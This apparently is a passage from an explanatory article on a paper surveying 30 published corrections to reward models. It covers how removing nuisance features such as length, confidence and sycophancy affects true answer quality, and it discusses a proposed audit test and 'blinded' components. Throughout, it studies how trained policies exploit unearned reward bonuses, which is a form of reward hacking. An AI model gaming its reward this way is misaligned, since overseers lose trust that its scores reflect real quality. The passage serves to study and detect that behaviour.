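None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed has enough reported evidence to certify success. Five reduced true quality in at least one setting, though for two of them the reduction appeared only in the tests just described. Twelve others improved the policy's answers, but other nuisances were not adequately tracked. These twelve include Shen and colleagues' noisy expert, *ODIN*, and the training pairs with unrelated responses. The outcome of the remaining 13, including the susceptibility method, is undetermined.

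The paper also proves that a sufficient test exists. Engineers train one policy on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They then measure the change in true quality and in every other nuisance, and find the outcome in the table of six. This is true almost by definition, because those are the quantities that define the outcomes. The practical advice has more substance:

- Use the corrected reward to select answers or to train a policy briefly, with at least two starting policies from different model families.
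- Track length, confidence and sycophancy, whichever of them the correction targets.
- Judge quality with something independent of the reward, such as factual accuracy.
- Report how much the spread of the reward scores changed.

If quality falls, engineers should also try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something useful.

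Passing the test shows only that the separation worked for the nuisance features tested. Where no answer key exists, people or another model must judge "true quality", and they have biases of their own.

### Does this apply to blinding?

The proof is about a correction that subtracts a named feature, but it holds however engineers arrived at the corrected reward. A blinded component that removed the same length term from the artificial reward would produce the same four outcomes, so audit scores alone can't show that a blinding method worked either.

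The experiment applies less well to a blinded component. An explicit length penalty rewards shortening an answer no matter how short it already is, which may be what drove out the hedging. A working blinded component removes only the unearned bonus for length, so equally good answers of different lengths should score the same. It may also capture several nuisance features at once, leaving the policy fewer to exploit. But an overconfident component acts as a length penalty, and one that still picks up quality reduces the reward for quality itself. No experiment in the paper trains a policy against a reward corrected by a blinded component.

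Blinding is attractive because nobody has to list the nuisances, but the proposed test requires a list. Engineers could partly avoid this by keeping the component they would normally discard and using it to score both policies' answers. If its average score rises under the corrected reward, the policy may still be exploiting something the component learned. If the component is leaky, the score could also rise because the answers got better, so this measurement is only as reliable as the leakage tests that precede it. The score would not reflect a nuisance the component never learned, so length, confidence and sycophancy still need separate measurements.
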